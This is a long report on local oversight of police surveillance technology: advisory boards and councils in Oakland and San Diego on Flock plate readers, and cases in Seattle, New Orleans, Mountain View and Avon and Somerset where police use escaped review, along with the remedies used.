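The volunteer boards in Oakland and San Diego both advised against licence plate readers from Flock Safety, but the elected councils, which have the final say, approved them anyway. On 16 November 2026, San Diego's council voted to stop using the readers. People who want boards to have a veto can cite the approvals, while those who think advice and an elected decision are enough can cite San Diego's reversal, though it came more than three years after San Diego's board first objected.

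### Oakland's council overrules its commission

The California Highway Patrol brought Flock's cameras to Oakland in 2024, hiring the company to install 480 of them in the city and along nearby highways, and Oakland's police signed a three-year agreement to use the data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). Flock owns the cameras it installs. Police forces that subscribe can search records from their own city and sometimes from other places, so a council that approves the cameras also has to trust the controls on who else can search its city's records.

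In autumn 2025 the Oakland police proposed a two-year contract to keep 292 license plate readers running and add 40 cameras with live video. The Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4–2 against expanding the network, and two of its members resigned. On 17 November Brian Hofer, its former chair, sued the city, alleging that police had not followed their own rules for keeping the data from agencies outside California. The police said they had blocked those agencies since they started using the cameras.

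A council committee considered the contract the next day. More than 100 people signed up to speak, and the vast majority opposed it. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza described a few crimes the cameras had helped solve but did not give a total. The committee split 2–2, with Charlene Wang and Ken Houston in favour and Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown against. Oakland North reported that the tie would keep the contract from reaching the full council.

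The full council still voted on the contract four weeks later, on 16 December, and approved it 7–1 with only Fife against, according to Local News Matters. Brown, who had helped block it in committee, voted for it.

The council attached conditions to its approval. It limited how police may share the data and required two people to approve any new sharing with another agency. It ordered quarterly audits from the department, which was missing audits from before 2022. It also called for a new tender, which would give other companies a chance to replace Flock.

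These are the sort of conditions a privacy board asks for, but a council member who wanted the cameras could have drafted them without the commission's help. The commission voted 4–2 against the expansion, and other people were making similar demands. Hofer's lawsuit was about data sharing. Lisa Hoffman, who helps run an immigrant advocacy group, told the committee that Flock had broken its contracts with other sanctuary cities, which bar their police from helping federal immigration agents. She accused the company of sharing data for immigration enforcement and lying about it.

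It therefore remains uncertain where each condition came from. The limits on sharing and the audits address Hofer's complaint most directly, but by then he was a former chair suing the city. A commission draft from before December with the same wording would be much better evidence that the conditions came from the commission. Brown's change of vote suggests that the conditions may have mattered to the result, whoever wrote them, although the contract would have passed 6–2 without her.

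The annual report on the license plate readers came up for review in June 2026. In July, seven months after the council had tightened the rules on sharing, the city heard a police request to widen the searches that officers may run. The contract had still not been executed that August, so any condition that depended on it did not yet bind Flock.

### San Diego switches off its first cameras

The streetlight project that led to San Diego's ordinance began in 2016, when the city's Sustainability Department proposed it as a way to collect data on traffic and parking. More than a year passed before police realised that the new streetlights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article. PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees and campaigned against the cameras, republished the article.

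Police started using the footage in 2018 to investigate crimes, including a deadly shooting at a restaurant. It also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. But residents had agreed only to a traffic project, and by 2019 a coalition of local groups was campaigning for control over the city's surveillance technology. In September 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras switched off until the city had rules for them (Wray, 2022, *San Diego’s surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*).

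The city had no advisory board or surveillance ordinance at that point. Public pressure was enough to get the mayor to switch off more than 3,000 devices, but only after the city had bought them. The board later complained that residents were still paying interest on a loan for equipment that no longer worked.

The 2022 ordinance was supposed to prevent a repeat. It requires the board's advice, a council vote, and a yearly council review of every approved technology. The mayor can veto the council's decision, and six of the nine council members can override him. From the start, the law did not cover police officers on federal task forces. The council exempted them in June 2022, after the police chief said that federal agencies barred them from disclosing what technology they used.

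### The board objects to a tool with no named supplier

The board first met in March 2023 and soon received a police proposal for 500 streetlight cameras fitted with plate readers. On 22 June all six members present voted to recommend that the council reject it. KPBS's *San Diego advisory board says ‘no’ to streetlight camera plan* (2023) noted that the vote was "strictly advisory".

Most of the board's reasons concerned missing information. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's memorandum, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the police had not said which company would supply the plate readers. They had named the camera supplier, Ubicquia, only on 30 May, and had shown the board no contract. The board pointed out that many vendors had arrangements to share data with immigration authorities or police in other states, and it could not assess that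 risk without knowing the supplier.

The memorandum raised two other problems that a council might easily have missed. The police planned to put the third-largest number of devices in a district with the second-lowest number of crimes. Their use policy also listed possible uses without ruling out others, although the ordinance required a complete list.

The board recommended rejecting the proposals only "as currently written" and offered to help the police fix them. It reported that the police had not answered its requests to meet. The San Diego Police Department (2023), by contrast, said officers had presented the plan at nine community meetings and answered more than 100 questions and requests from the board. Both accounts can be true, since the police may have answered that many questions but not the ones about the vendor.

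On 1 August the council approved the cameras 7–2 and the plate readers 6–3. *San Diego City Council backs the return of smart streetlights* (Wray, 2023) reports that police said footage from the old cameras had helped in hundreds of investigations, and that people who had lost relatives to violence spoke in favour of the new ones. Lilly Irani, a professor and a member of the coalition that had campaigned for the ordinance, called the decision "a mockery" of the hours residents had put into the review.

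The council still had to approve the contract, which gave the board a second chance to influence the deal. In November the board unanimously sent the council advice on the terms. One of its concerns was that the contract did not prohibit the vendors from sharing data, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024). The council approved the deal with Ubicquia late that year, with Flock as the subcontractor for plate readers.

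Outside agencies gained access to the data soon after the readers went live in 2024. Todd Gloria, the current mayor, blamed a configuration error that briefly let other California agencies search the city's records. The police chief, Scott Wahl, called it "an honest miss" and said his department's auditing had caught it. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, puts the number of outside searches at nearly 13,000, including some by Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The board had given good advice by raising the question of outside access twice before the first reader went live, but the advice had little effect.

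### The council narrows the board's work

In early 2024 the council amended the ordinance at Gloria's request, to ease the backlog of reviews. Pegah Parsi, the board's vice chair, told Courthouse News that she had spent up to 100 hours on the work in some months. She still opposed the amendments because she feared police would start using technology that the public did not know about.

The City of San Diego's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 2, Article 10, Division 1* (2024) exempts fixed cameras that protect city buildings, databases run by other government agencies, and software that police use to analyse data from tools the city has already approved or exempted. It also exempts technology the city uses to investigate its own employees, including location trackers in city vehicles. The use of surveillance tools in staff investigations became a scandal two years later.

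The amendments did not decide the later votes on Flock, because plate readers stayed on the list of technologies that need review. They may have weakened the board in other ways. The board held no meetings between May and September 2024, and that July the police twice cited the law's emergency clause to deploy streetlight cameras before large public events.

On 5 November 2025, after seeing the plate readers in use, the board recommended that the city stop using them. A week later the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to disregard the recommendation, according to ABC 10News' *SD City Council says SDPD can keep using controversial surveillance technologies*. In December the full council reviewed 54 police technologies and approved 52 unanimously. It renewed the streetlight cameras 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3.

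Hundreds of people spoke at that meeting, most of them against the readers. The police credited the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and leading to more than 420 arrests. Councilmember Raul Campillo called the idea of giving up the readers "short-sighted", but he voted to give them up eleven months later.

### What San Diego ended, and how the votes shifted

The council's support for the readers collapsed in about five weeks. *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that Councilmember Stephen Whitburn came out against them on 13 October 2026, which gave opponents a majority. Whitburn feared that the data could help federal immigration enforcement. The following week, the council's budget committee voted 4–0 to end the programme. Kent Lee, one of the four, had supported the readers in 2025, but he now cited residents' fears that the data would be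 used against them and wanted to spend the city's limited money on other services.

But five votes might not have been enough. Gloria wanted to keep the readers, and opponents needed six votes to override a veto, according to PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026), another republished Union-Tribune article. Wahl argued that the readers had helped in more than 900 cases, including murders and kidnappings.

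The sixth vote came after *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed on 12 November that police had used the plate database to investigate one of their own officers. In 2025 the department's internal affairs unit was investigating him over a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. Investigators had the database searched for his personal car and hers to see whether the two had been near each other. The search found nothing.

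Campillo withdrew his support the same day and became the sixth opponent, according to La Prensa San Diego's *Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras* (2026). He is a likely candidate for mayor in 2028, so he had political reasons to distance himself from the programme besides his stated ones. Councilmember Marni von Wilpert switched too. By then at least four of the five members who had voted for the readers in December 2025 had turned against them. On 13 November Gloria announced he would not use his veto.

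The police defended the searches by saying their policy did not limit the readers to criminal investigations. The board had raised nearly the same problem in 2023, when it complained that the list of permitted uses was open-ended. Even the police officers' union objected to the searches and demanded that the city stop using Flock in non-criminal investigations.

San Diego's council voted on 16 November as part of its yearly review. It withdrew permission for the plate readers 7–0, with two members absent, and for the streetlight cameras 5–2. It let the police keep dozens of other technologies, as NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports. KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that the votes ended a $2 million annual agreement with Ubicquia and Flock.

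The council withdrew the police department's authority to use plate readers. News reports mostly said that the city had ended its Flock contract, but the decision was broader, since the department presumably couldn't hire one of Flock's competitors either. The police can submit a new proposal under the ordinance, so the council did not ban plate readers permanently.

By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators who were closing down the system had lost access to it. The city planned to keep records that police had already saved as evidence and delete the rest. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost to the city. San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut down a network of mounted plate readers.

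### What decided each vote

| Vote | The advisory board's position | The council's decision |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, August 2023 | Reject as written, 6–0 | Approved cameras 7–2 and plate readers 6–3 |
| San Diego, December 2025 | Stop using the plate readers | Renewed cameras 6–2 and plate readers 5–3 |
| Oakland, December 2025 | Against expansion, 4–2 | Approved 7–1, with conditions |
| San Diego, November 2026 | Had advised stopping a year earlier | Ended plate readers 7–0 and cameras 5–2 |

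The board's advice can't explain why San Diego changed course, because the board had opposed the readers since 2023. The advice may have helped indirectly by giving campaigners and council members a list of weaknesses to watch for. But none of the council members who switched in 2026 is on record as crediting the board. They talked about immigration, public trust and money.

Public pressure explains more, although opposition at a hearing doesn't reliably predict the result, because people who wait hours to speak may not represent voters as a whole. Most speakers opposed the licence-plate readers at Oakland's committee hearing and at San Diego's 2025 meeting, and both councils approved them anyway. The San Diego coalition's advantage was probably its persistence. It had been organising for seven years, and the annual review required the council to vote again on a fixed date.

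Flock's conduct seems to have influenced the conditions Oakland set more than the decision itself. The council demanded a new tender, which makes sense if members wanted plate readers but did not trust the company. The outside searches were not enough to end San Diego's programme either, as its council knew about them when it renewed the readers in 2025. In 2026 five of the seven members present also voted to withdraw permission for Ubicquia's cameras, which suggests that their objections went beyond Flock.

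A vote in Albany, a small city near Oakland, also helps to separate dislike of Flock from dislike of plate readers. In September 2026, as its contract with Flock ran out, the city council rejected a new plate-reader contract with Motorola. The new contract would have reduced the number of cameras, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). Residents still worried about surveillance, particularly of immigrants, with a different supplier.

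Fear of federal immigration enforcement is the best explanation for the majority that formed in San Diego in October 2026. Whitburn gave it as his reason, and Henry Foster III, who brought the proposal to the budget committee, described conversations with residents that ended in tears. The misuse story came out a month later, so it can't have created that majority, but it did add the sixth vote and probably helped persuade Gloria not to fight.

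Oakland's council heard the same fears but approved the cameras. The four suggested causes (the board's advice, public pressure, Flock's conduct and fear of immigration enforcement) all favoured refusal, so none of them explains the approval. Most members seem to have believed that the cameras reduced crime in a city short of police. Wang even cited immigrants' safety as a reason to approve the cameras.

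Both councils approved plate readers in December 2025. San Diego voted again eleven months later, after national opposition to Flock had grown. That timing may explain the different outcomes better than a greater willingness by San Diego's council to refuse a tool.

### What a board veto would have changed

If both boards had held a veto, the Oakland commission's 4–2 vote would have stopped the expansion, and San Diego's 2023 proposal would have failed, at least in its original form. San Diego would have avoided about $3.5 million in installation costs and the outside searches of its data. But its police would have lost a tool that they say helped in more than 900 cases, though nobody knows how many of those they would have solved without it.

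Who had the final say mattered a great deal in these cases, but that alone doesn't show that the board should have had it. In San Diego, six volunteers on the board would have blocked a proposal that at least six of the nine elected council members supported in both votes. Residents could vote out council members they disagreed with, but not board members.

The police could leave the San Diego board's questions unanswered because they needed only the council's votes. With a veto, the board could have insisted on answers, and the police might well have returned with a stricter policy that the board was willing to approve. A narrower power would have achieved much of this. The city could bar the council from voting until the board decides that the police have supplied everything the ordinance requires.

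The boards might also have voted differently if they had had more power. Advisers can vote no knowing that the council will take responsibility for the decision, and some might be more cautious if their vote were final. Appointments would change too, since a mayor of Oakland who wanted plate readers would choose commissioners much more carefully if the commission could block the technology.

San Diego's reversal supports the case for elected control, with two reservations. The council took more than three years to adopt its board's recommendation, and did so partly because a journalist found out about searches from the year before. The majority also needed either a sixth vote or the mayor's consent, so for a month in autumn 2026 the police kept using the readers even though most of the council opposed them.

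### How to tell the causes apart

The Flock votes are poor evidence of whether the board's advice affects the council's decisions, because so much else was happening at once. The 52 other technologies that San Diego's council approved unanimously in December 2025 would be a better test, because they attracted far less attention. A researcher could compare the board's recommendation on each with the policy the council adopted. If the council accepted the board's changes on tools that nobody was protesting, that would be good evidence that advice has an effect of its own. If it ignored them too, the board probably matters only when the public turns out to support it.

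Researchers could test the effect of Flock's conduct by comparing cities that considered replacing Flock with another company. Cities that accepted the replacement were mainly worried about the vendor, while those that refused, as Albany did, objected to more than the vendor. Oakland's tender could provide another case. If the council readily approves a different company on the same terms, that would suggest its doubts in 2025 were mostly about Flock.

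Fear of immigration enforcement is harder to isolate because it rose at the same time as public pressure. Dated private messages between council members and their staff would show what worried them before they prepared their public statements. Polls from each council district could show whether members followed their voters or the people at the hearing. It would also help to know how councils voted in places where residents had little reason to fear immigration raids but had heard the same reports about Flock.

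None of this would show directly what a board with a veto would have done. To find that out, researchers would need a city to give its board a binding vote on some tools and leave others to the council, preferably assigning the tools at random. They could then compare how much information police supplied, how long approval took, and how often each body rejected a tool.

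## How police use has escaped approval

A council's vote on a tool matters only if police wait for it and keep to its terms. Police can bypass review by breaking the rules or by using a tool in a way the rules' wording doesn't cover. The known cases range from one detective using a free trial to a private camera network that sent alerts to officers' phones across New Orleans. In several cases, police and their critics still disagree about whether anyone broke a rule.

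### A detective's free trial in Seattle

In autumn 2019, a Seattle detective on a computer forensics course heard about Clearview AI from another student. The company's software compares a photo of a face with billions of pictures taken from the web. The detective signed up for a free trial with his police email address. Seattle's surveillance ordinance, which gives the city council the final say, had been in force for about a year, and the department had said publicly that it stopped using facial recognition in 2018.

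The detective ran about 30 searches, 10 for Seattle cases and 20 for other forces, and found one match, for an outside agency. He told no supervisor and kept no record of the searches, not even the case numbers, according to the city's police watchdog (Myerberg, 2021, *Closed Case Summary*). A free trial also produces no purchase order, so the finance office had no reason to ask about it.

A local blogger, Bridget Brululo, asked the department in June 2020 for records showing whether anyone there used Clearview. The department took until November to produce about 200 emails. PubliCola's *SPD Detective's Use of Prohibited Facial Recognition Software Raises Questions About Surveillance* (2020) reports that most were Clearview's advertising, but some showed the detective in contact with the company. The ACLU of Washington wrote to the mayor that police had violated the ordinance.

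Andrew Myerberg, who directed the watchdog, disagreed. The ordinance covers technology that can "observe or analyze the movements, behavior, or actions of identifiable individuals", and he concluded that software that identifies a person from a photo does not do that. His reading is defensible, but it puts one of the most controversial police tools outside the city's review. Myerberg did find the detective's conduct unprofessional, partly because the detective had called the software controversial and a grey area. The detective was suspended for one day without pay.

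The city's inspector general, Lisa Judge, was more worried about other officers doing the same. In *Systemic Risks to Compliance with Chapter 14.18 of Seattle Municipal Code*, Judge (2020) noted that an officer had described trying the software on his phone, and she asked the department to forbid officers to use personal devices to get round the city's review. The police manual contained no instructions on the ordinance, and officers had received no training on it. That November, the department emailed all staff a reminder that did not mention facial recognition. The following June, the Seattle Office of Police Accountability's *Management Action Recommendation* (2021) urged the police chief to prohibit the technology or ask the city to clarify the law.

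### Oakland's missing audits

Oakland's police were open about having license plate readers but failed to keep the records that would have shown how they used the readers. Their 2016 policy required them to audit the system, report on it every year and delete plate records after six months. For five years they filed no annual reports. In early 2021, when the Privacy Advisory Commission asked about the audits, police admitted that they had done none and that their equipment could not support audits.

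On 4 February the seven commissioners present voted unanimously to recommend that police stop using the readers at once and wait two years before asking to use them again. According to the findings attached to the motion, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2021), police promised audits in a draft policy when they knew the system couldn't perform them. But the commission only advises, and in May the council's public safety committee let police keep using the readers and told them to hand over the missing documents.

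The police returned in August with annual reports for 2019 and 2020, but still no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. They also admitted that since 2019 they had been keeping each plate record for two years. According to Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021), they had made this change on legal advice without asking the commission or the council, and let the FBI search the data without the requests their policy required.

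Brian Hofer, then the commission's chair, had been asking for the access records since 2019. The police told him to file a public records request, as any resident could, and then did not hand over everything he asked for. He sued in September 2021, as a private citizen and as head of Secure Justice. By then the other commissioners were worn out too. When the city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, suggested forming a smaller group to work with the police, nobody volunteered, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model, some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is* (2021).

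DeVries attributed the trouble to misunderstandings and a heavy workload, and doubted that anyone had meant to obstruct the commission. That may explain some of the late paperwork, but not why police quadrupled the time they kept people's records while the written policy still specified six months.

The commission voted again for a two-year halt that November, as the Oakland Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader 2021 Annual Report* (2022) records. The council eventually chose a compromise that let the police keep the readers despite five years of missing reports. It restored the six-month limit, required quarterly reports and gave the police $16,000 for software to produce them, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland action on license plate readers tries to balance violent crime worries*.

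### Alerts from a private network in New Orleans

New Orleans has no review board, and its council sets the rules on facial recognition. The council banned the technology in 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to use it only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. Police had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police then had to report the search to the council.

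From early 2023 police also had a much faster method. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former officer Bryan Lagarde, began adding facial recognition cameras to its private network and eventually had more than 200. When a camera spotted someone on Lagarde's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that police had left all the resulting cases out of their reports to the council. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges.

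Officers liked the alerts, probably because they seemed to lead to more arrests than the official procedure. Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34 arrests, while the official procedure had helped with one since October 2022. Nobody can check Project NOLA's figure because neither it nor the city publishes a full list of cases.

The Post began requesting records in February 2025. In early April a police captain identified the alerts as a possible problem, and the chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Lagarde to turn them off. The newspaper published its findings in May. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Lagarde said he had been open about the system from the start. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said the ordinance allowed some facial recognition but not live facial recognition by an outside group.

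The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, compared Project NOLA to a neighbour who looks out of her window and reports a crime. The comparison fits an unprompted tip, but police also asked Lagarde for help that a neighbour couldn't give. In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief gave him stills from city cameras. Lagarde used his own footage and facial recognition to find a likely name, and after police got a warrant, he put the man on the watch list. A few days later, the cameras detected him. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the facial recognition.

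Even during the pause, alerts kept going to Project NOLA's staff, who, according to Lagarde, passed suspects' locations to police by phone, text and email. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes an ordinance the council considered that summer, which would have authorised the system after the fact. The council never enacted one. In November, after Kirkpatrick visited Lagarde, officers regained remote access to the cameras, but their live alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

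Emails obtained by Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, show that officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects that same month. Wollenweber filed complaints, which the department dismissed because, it said, sending a photo was not a "use" of facial recognition. On that reading, police could have any photo searched without following the ordinance, as long as someone else ran the search. Jay Stanley of the ACLU, which wants the system stopped, thinks officers probably kept sending photos into 2026, but concedes that he has no proof (*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, 2026).

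Police can also get around a local ban by using another force. The Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin and San Francisco, where officials had banned facial recognition, covertly asked police in neighbouring towns to run searches for them. A city ordinance binds only the city's own staff, so the neighbouring officers may not have broken any rule.

### A search setting in Mountain View

Police in Mountain View, California, seem to have wanted to follow the rules. The city council approved a contract with Flock Safety in May 2024, and the police department's policy let other California forces search the city's license plate records only with the department's permission. State law already barred sharing the records outside California.

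From August to November 2024, however, a nationwide search setting was active on the only camera then installed. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that Flock turned it on without the police department's knowledge. The agencies whose searches reached the camera included two offices of the federal firearms bureau, an air force base in Virginia and a national recreation area in Nevada. Flock did not keep the records that would show whether any of them received license plate data.

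A second setting let police across California search the camera data for 17 months. About 75 agencies had permission to do so. More than 250 agencies without permission also searched the data, making roughly 600,000 searches in a year, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). Because one search can cover many cities' cameras at once, that number is a better measure of how exposed the data was than of interest in Mountain View. The reasons for the searches might have shown how many concerned the city, but police blacked them out before releasing the records.

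The city says its own audit found the problem. Police chief Mike Canfield told the Voice that the newspaper's records request, filed the previous July, had partly prompted the audit. Earlier audits had mostly checked searches by Mountain View's own officers, so they could not have caught searches by outsiders. Asked why nobody had noticed sooner, Canfield said, "I couldn't tell you." Flock had found and corrected the nationwide setting in 2024 but did not tell him, according to KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts*.

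Canfield switched off all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, after the Voice's story appeared. Three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract (City of Mountain View, *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). Santa Cruz and Los Altos Hills had ended theirs in January. On the day of Mountain View's vote, Santa Clara County's supervisors voted 3–2 to bar the county sheriff from hiring Flock for license plate readers, Local News Matters reports.

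Approval before purchase could not have prevented this, because the contract and policy the council approved were sound on this point. San Diego's mayor blamed a similar error for the outside searches there. A council that approves a tool run from a vendor's servers also needs a way to check that the settings still match the policy, because a yearly police report won't include changes the police don't know about.

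### Exemptions, emergencies and broad categories

Some tools escape review because the law does not cover them. Of the sixteen laws in the Belfer Center comparison, only four applied to every department without exceptions for some police technologies or investigations. Four did not cover equipment from the federal government, and five did not cover tools already in use. Many excluded cameras attached to government property, which, read literally, could exempt a powerful camera on a streetlight.

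Police who rely on an exemption are acting legally, and councils sometimes grant one knowingly, as San Diego's did for officers on federal task forces. San Francisco's voters did something similar with Proposition E. The people who bargained for the law may still be surprised by how much it leaves out, and they can change that only by amending it.

Emergency clauses cause more argument, because police decide on the spot whether they face an emergency. The Secure Justice petition disputes two Oakland drone flights from 2020. One was in January, when police used a drone to light the outside of a building during a planned search. It is hard to call that an emergency, since police had already had time to get a warrant for the search.

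The second flight, in June, was part of a search for a missing 12-year-old girl. Secure Justice objected that the police report identified no imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most parents would probably consider a missing 12-year-old to be in such danger, and so might most council members. According to the petition, police sent neither report to the council, which could have said how it wanted the clause read.

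New York's police have narrowed their duties under the city's disclosure law by writing policies that each cover a broad group of tools. When they buy a new device that fits an existing group, they can treat the old policy as covering it, and the public may learn little about what the device can do. The council has no veto, so residents lose most of what the law offers when the documents are vague.

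### The ethics group in Avon and Somerset

Avon and Somerset Police, the force that covers Bristol, worked with the city council on a database of local people and used it to build models that scored adults and children for risk. The database held data on more than 90 per cent of Bristol's population, including mental health records, housing status and free school meals. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that the police and council ran two of the models for years, then quietly shut them down after finding the scores inaccurate and unfit for operational use. Anna Cardoso works for Liberty, a civil liberties group whose journalists investigated the database.

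The force said it had a dedicated ethics group to review its AI systems. According to the reply to a records request filed in 2023, the group had never met because the force had produced no model "for which potential ethical issues have been identified". This broke none of the group's rules, because the force itself decided whether a model raised an ethical question.

The staff may have sincerely believed this. People who have spent months building a risk model to protect children may not see it as an ethical problem, which is a good reason to ask someone else. An outside police ethics committee had already warned in 2016 that the public must be told how and why the force was making predictions. The West Midlands committee at least meets regularly, even when no one has declared a problem.

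A better trigger would depend on facts the force can't easily dispute. For example, any model that scores named people could go to the group automatically. Members could also have the right to ask for the full list of models. These rules would still miss improvised uses, such as the West Midlands officers' reliance on Copilot. Derbyshire also has a case of this kind, in which several rape convictions are under review because a detective allegedly gave a chatbot biased prompts while preparing evidence.

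### Why the known cases are a minimum

The discoveries in Seattle, New Orleans, Mountain View, and Avon and Somerset each began with a request from a journalist or a member of the public. Oakland is the main exception. Its commission noticed the missing audits, but only after several years. If cases come to light mostly when an outsider happens to ask, there must be others that remain undiscovered.

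The outsider also needs a written record to find unapproved use. The Seattle detective left one because he had used his work email. The watchdog searched the department's emails for other officers with Clearview accounts and found none, but that search would have missed an officer who had signed up with a private address. The date the detective started is also uncertain, because he remembered hearing about the software in October 2019, while the ACLU of Washington traced its use back to September.

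Private organizations often control the records of police use. Project NOLA is a private body, so public records laws don't cover its files, and Lagarde says he posts only a small fraction of his matches. Flock had not kept its records of the nationwide searches. Wollenweber said that New Orleans police became less responsive to his requests and gave him nothing dated after November 2025. A requester who gets no documents can't tell whether there was anything to find.

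We can't tell from these cases how often police bypass approval. The cases come largely from places with persistent activists or a local newspaper, and those places may have more violations than others or just more people looking for them. To estimate a rate, an auditor would have to pick police forces at random and inspect their accounts, network logs and data-sharing settings.

The count may also be too high, because some of these cases may not be violations. Myerberg thought Seattle's ordinance did not cover Clearview, and police in New Orleans deny that officers "used" facial recognition. These disputes are a good reason not to call every case unlawful, but in both cities police used facial recognition to look for people without the review that residents had reason to expect.

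### Which remedies anyone has used

In April 2021, Rebecca Williams found no readily available evidence that anyone had used the penalties in the sixteen laws she compared for the Belfer Center. Some of those laws let a city discipline or prosecute staff, or cancel a contract. There have been some consequences since then, but few came from the ordinances' own penalties.

| Remedy | Where someone used it | Result |
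|---|---|---|
| Suspending the tool | Mountain View and New Orleans, by the police chief | Mountain View's cameras never came back on; New Orleans officers kept sending photos |
| Private lawsuit | Oakland and Marin County | Settlements in both; a new suit says Oakland broke its settlement |
| State lawsuit | El Cajon | Still in court in October 2026 |
| Outside investigation | Seattle | One-day suspension, a reminder to staff and advice to change the rules |
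| Ending the vendor's contract | Mountain View, Santa Cruz, Los Altos Hills | Police lost Flock's cameras |
| Cutting the police budget | None of these cases | |

Suspension is the fastest remedy, but in both cities the police chief ordered it. When Oakland's commission asked for a suspension the police did not want, the council refused. A chief who pauses a tool can also restart it or define the pause narrowly, so the remedy depends on the chief's willingness to enforce it. Canfield handled the pause properly by leaving the cameras off until the council could decide.

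Lawsuits can force police to act against their will, but slowly. Hofer's 2021 case did not settle until 2024. Oakland agreed to follow a revised police order on plate readers, but Hofer's 2025 suit alleges that the city broke that order "from the first day", according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025). If he is right, the settlement changed very little. Hofer was an unusually well-informed plaintiff with a non-profit behind him. Most residents would struggle to bring such a case, and in some cities they would gain little from winning, since Seattle's law offers only a court order and Berkeley's caps damages at $15,000.

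A lawsuit under state law succeeded more quickly. Three residents of Marin County, north of San Francisco, sued their sheriff in October 2021 for sharing license plate data outside California, and they settled by June 2022. EFF reports that the settlement ended the practice. Officials in La Mesa, near San Diego, had paused their own out-of-state sharing while they waited for the outcome.

Reporters' questions worked faster still. Police in Carlsbad, Coronado and Oceanside stopped sharing plate data with other states after inewsource (2022), a San Diego news organisation, asked about it, and before it had published anything. Asking took little effort, but it worked only where police minded being embarrassed, and El Cajon's police did not. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses them of sharing data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies despite repeated warnings, and Coffey (2026),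 in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*, reports that the case is still going on. El Cajon's police also searched Mountain View's data about 7,000 times in a year, with Mountain View's permission. Mountain View withdrew that permission in January 2026, when the Voice asked why El Cajon had access.

Outside investigators have a mixed record. Seattle's two watchdogs established what the detective had done and explained why it could happen again, faster than any lawsuit would have. But they started only after Brululo's request had exposed him. In New Orleans, a federally mandated audit in 2023 recorded investigators' complaints that the official facial recognition procedure was slow. Officers were already getting Project NOLA's alerts that year, but the public didn't hear about them until 2025. Hofer concluded from Oakland's troubles that volunteer oversight can't work without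 an inspector general, meaning full-time staff with direct access to the data.

None of these cities cut its police budget as a punishment. Ending a contract takes a tool away from the police, but the vendor bears much of the loss. Oakland gave its police extra money to produce the reports they had failed to file. Liberty wants the British government to fund new technology for police forces only if they can show that it is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. That would at least make this funding depend on evidence, though somebody independent would have to check the evidence.

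Excluding evidence from trial might worry detectives more than any of this, because they could lose a conviction. But few of the ordinances allow it, and defendants can't ask a judge to exclude a tool's results unless they know police used it. In most of the New Orleans arrests for which police released detailed records, the officers' reports did not mention the facial recognition match.

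## Can reviewers understand the tools and keep pace?

Police can follow every rule in a surveillance ordinance and still get approval from people who don't understand the tool. Most advisers are part-time volunteers who work mainly from documents that the police or another city department wrote. Among the cities with boards, Seattle has the oldest ordinance, from 2017. Its Community Surveillance Working Group has an advisory role, and the city council makes the decisions.

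### Seattle's queue

In November 2017 Seattle listed 28 surveillance technologies, 19 of which belonged to the police. Two years later it cut the list to 26 and set a schedule for reviewing them in four groups. By September 2021 the council had approved eight police tools and rejected none, according to Southerland. That is about two a year, and police were already using them.

The reviews of plate readers give an idea of the workload. The document on readers for parking enforcement was 327 pages long, and the one on readers for patrol cars was 353. The patrol readers collected 37,000 plates in 24 hours, or about 13.5 million a year. As evidence that the readers were worth having, police described six arrests for serious crimes but gave no dates for them.

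The working group responded in April 2019. It asked the council to limit the readers to criminal investigations and to cut the time police could keep the records from 90 days to 45. The council approved the readers in early 2021 with a limit on access much like the one the group wanted, but it kept the 90 days and did not have to give a reason.

The volunteers evidently understood plate readers well enough to make a sensible request. *Wilson Pauses Surveillance Camera Expansion, Pending Data Security Audit* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Washington State passed a law in 2026 limiting retention of plate-reader data to 21 days, less than half the period the group had requested. In this case the group's weakness was a lack of power, and more expertise would not have helped much.

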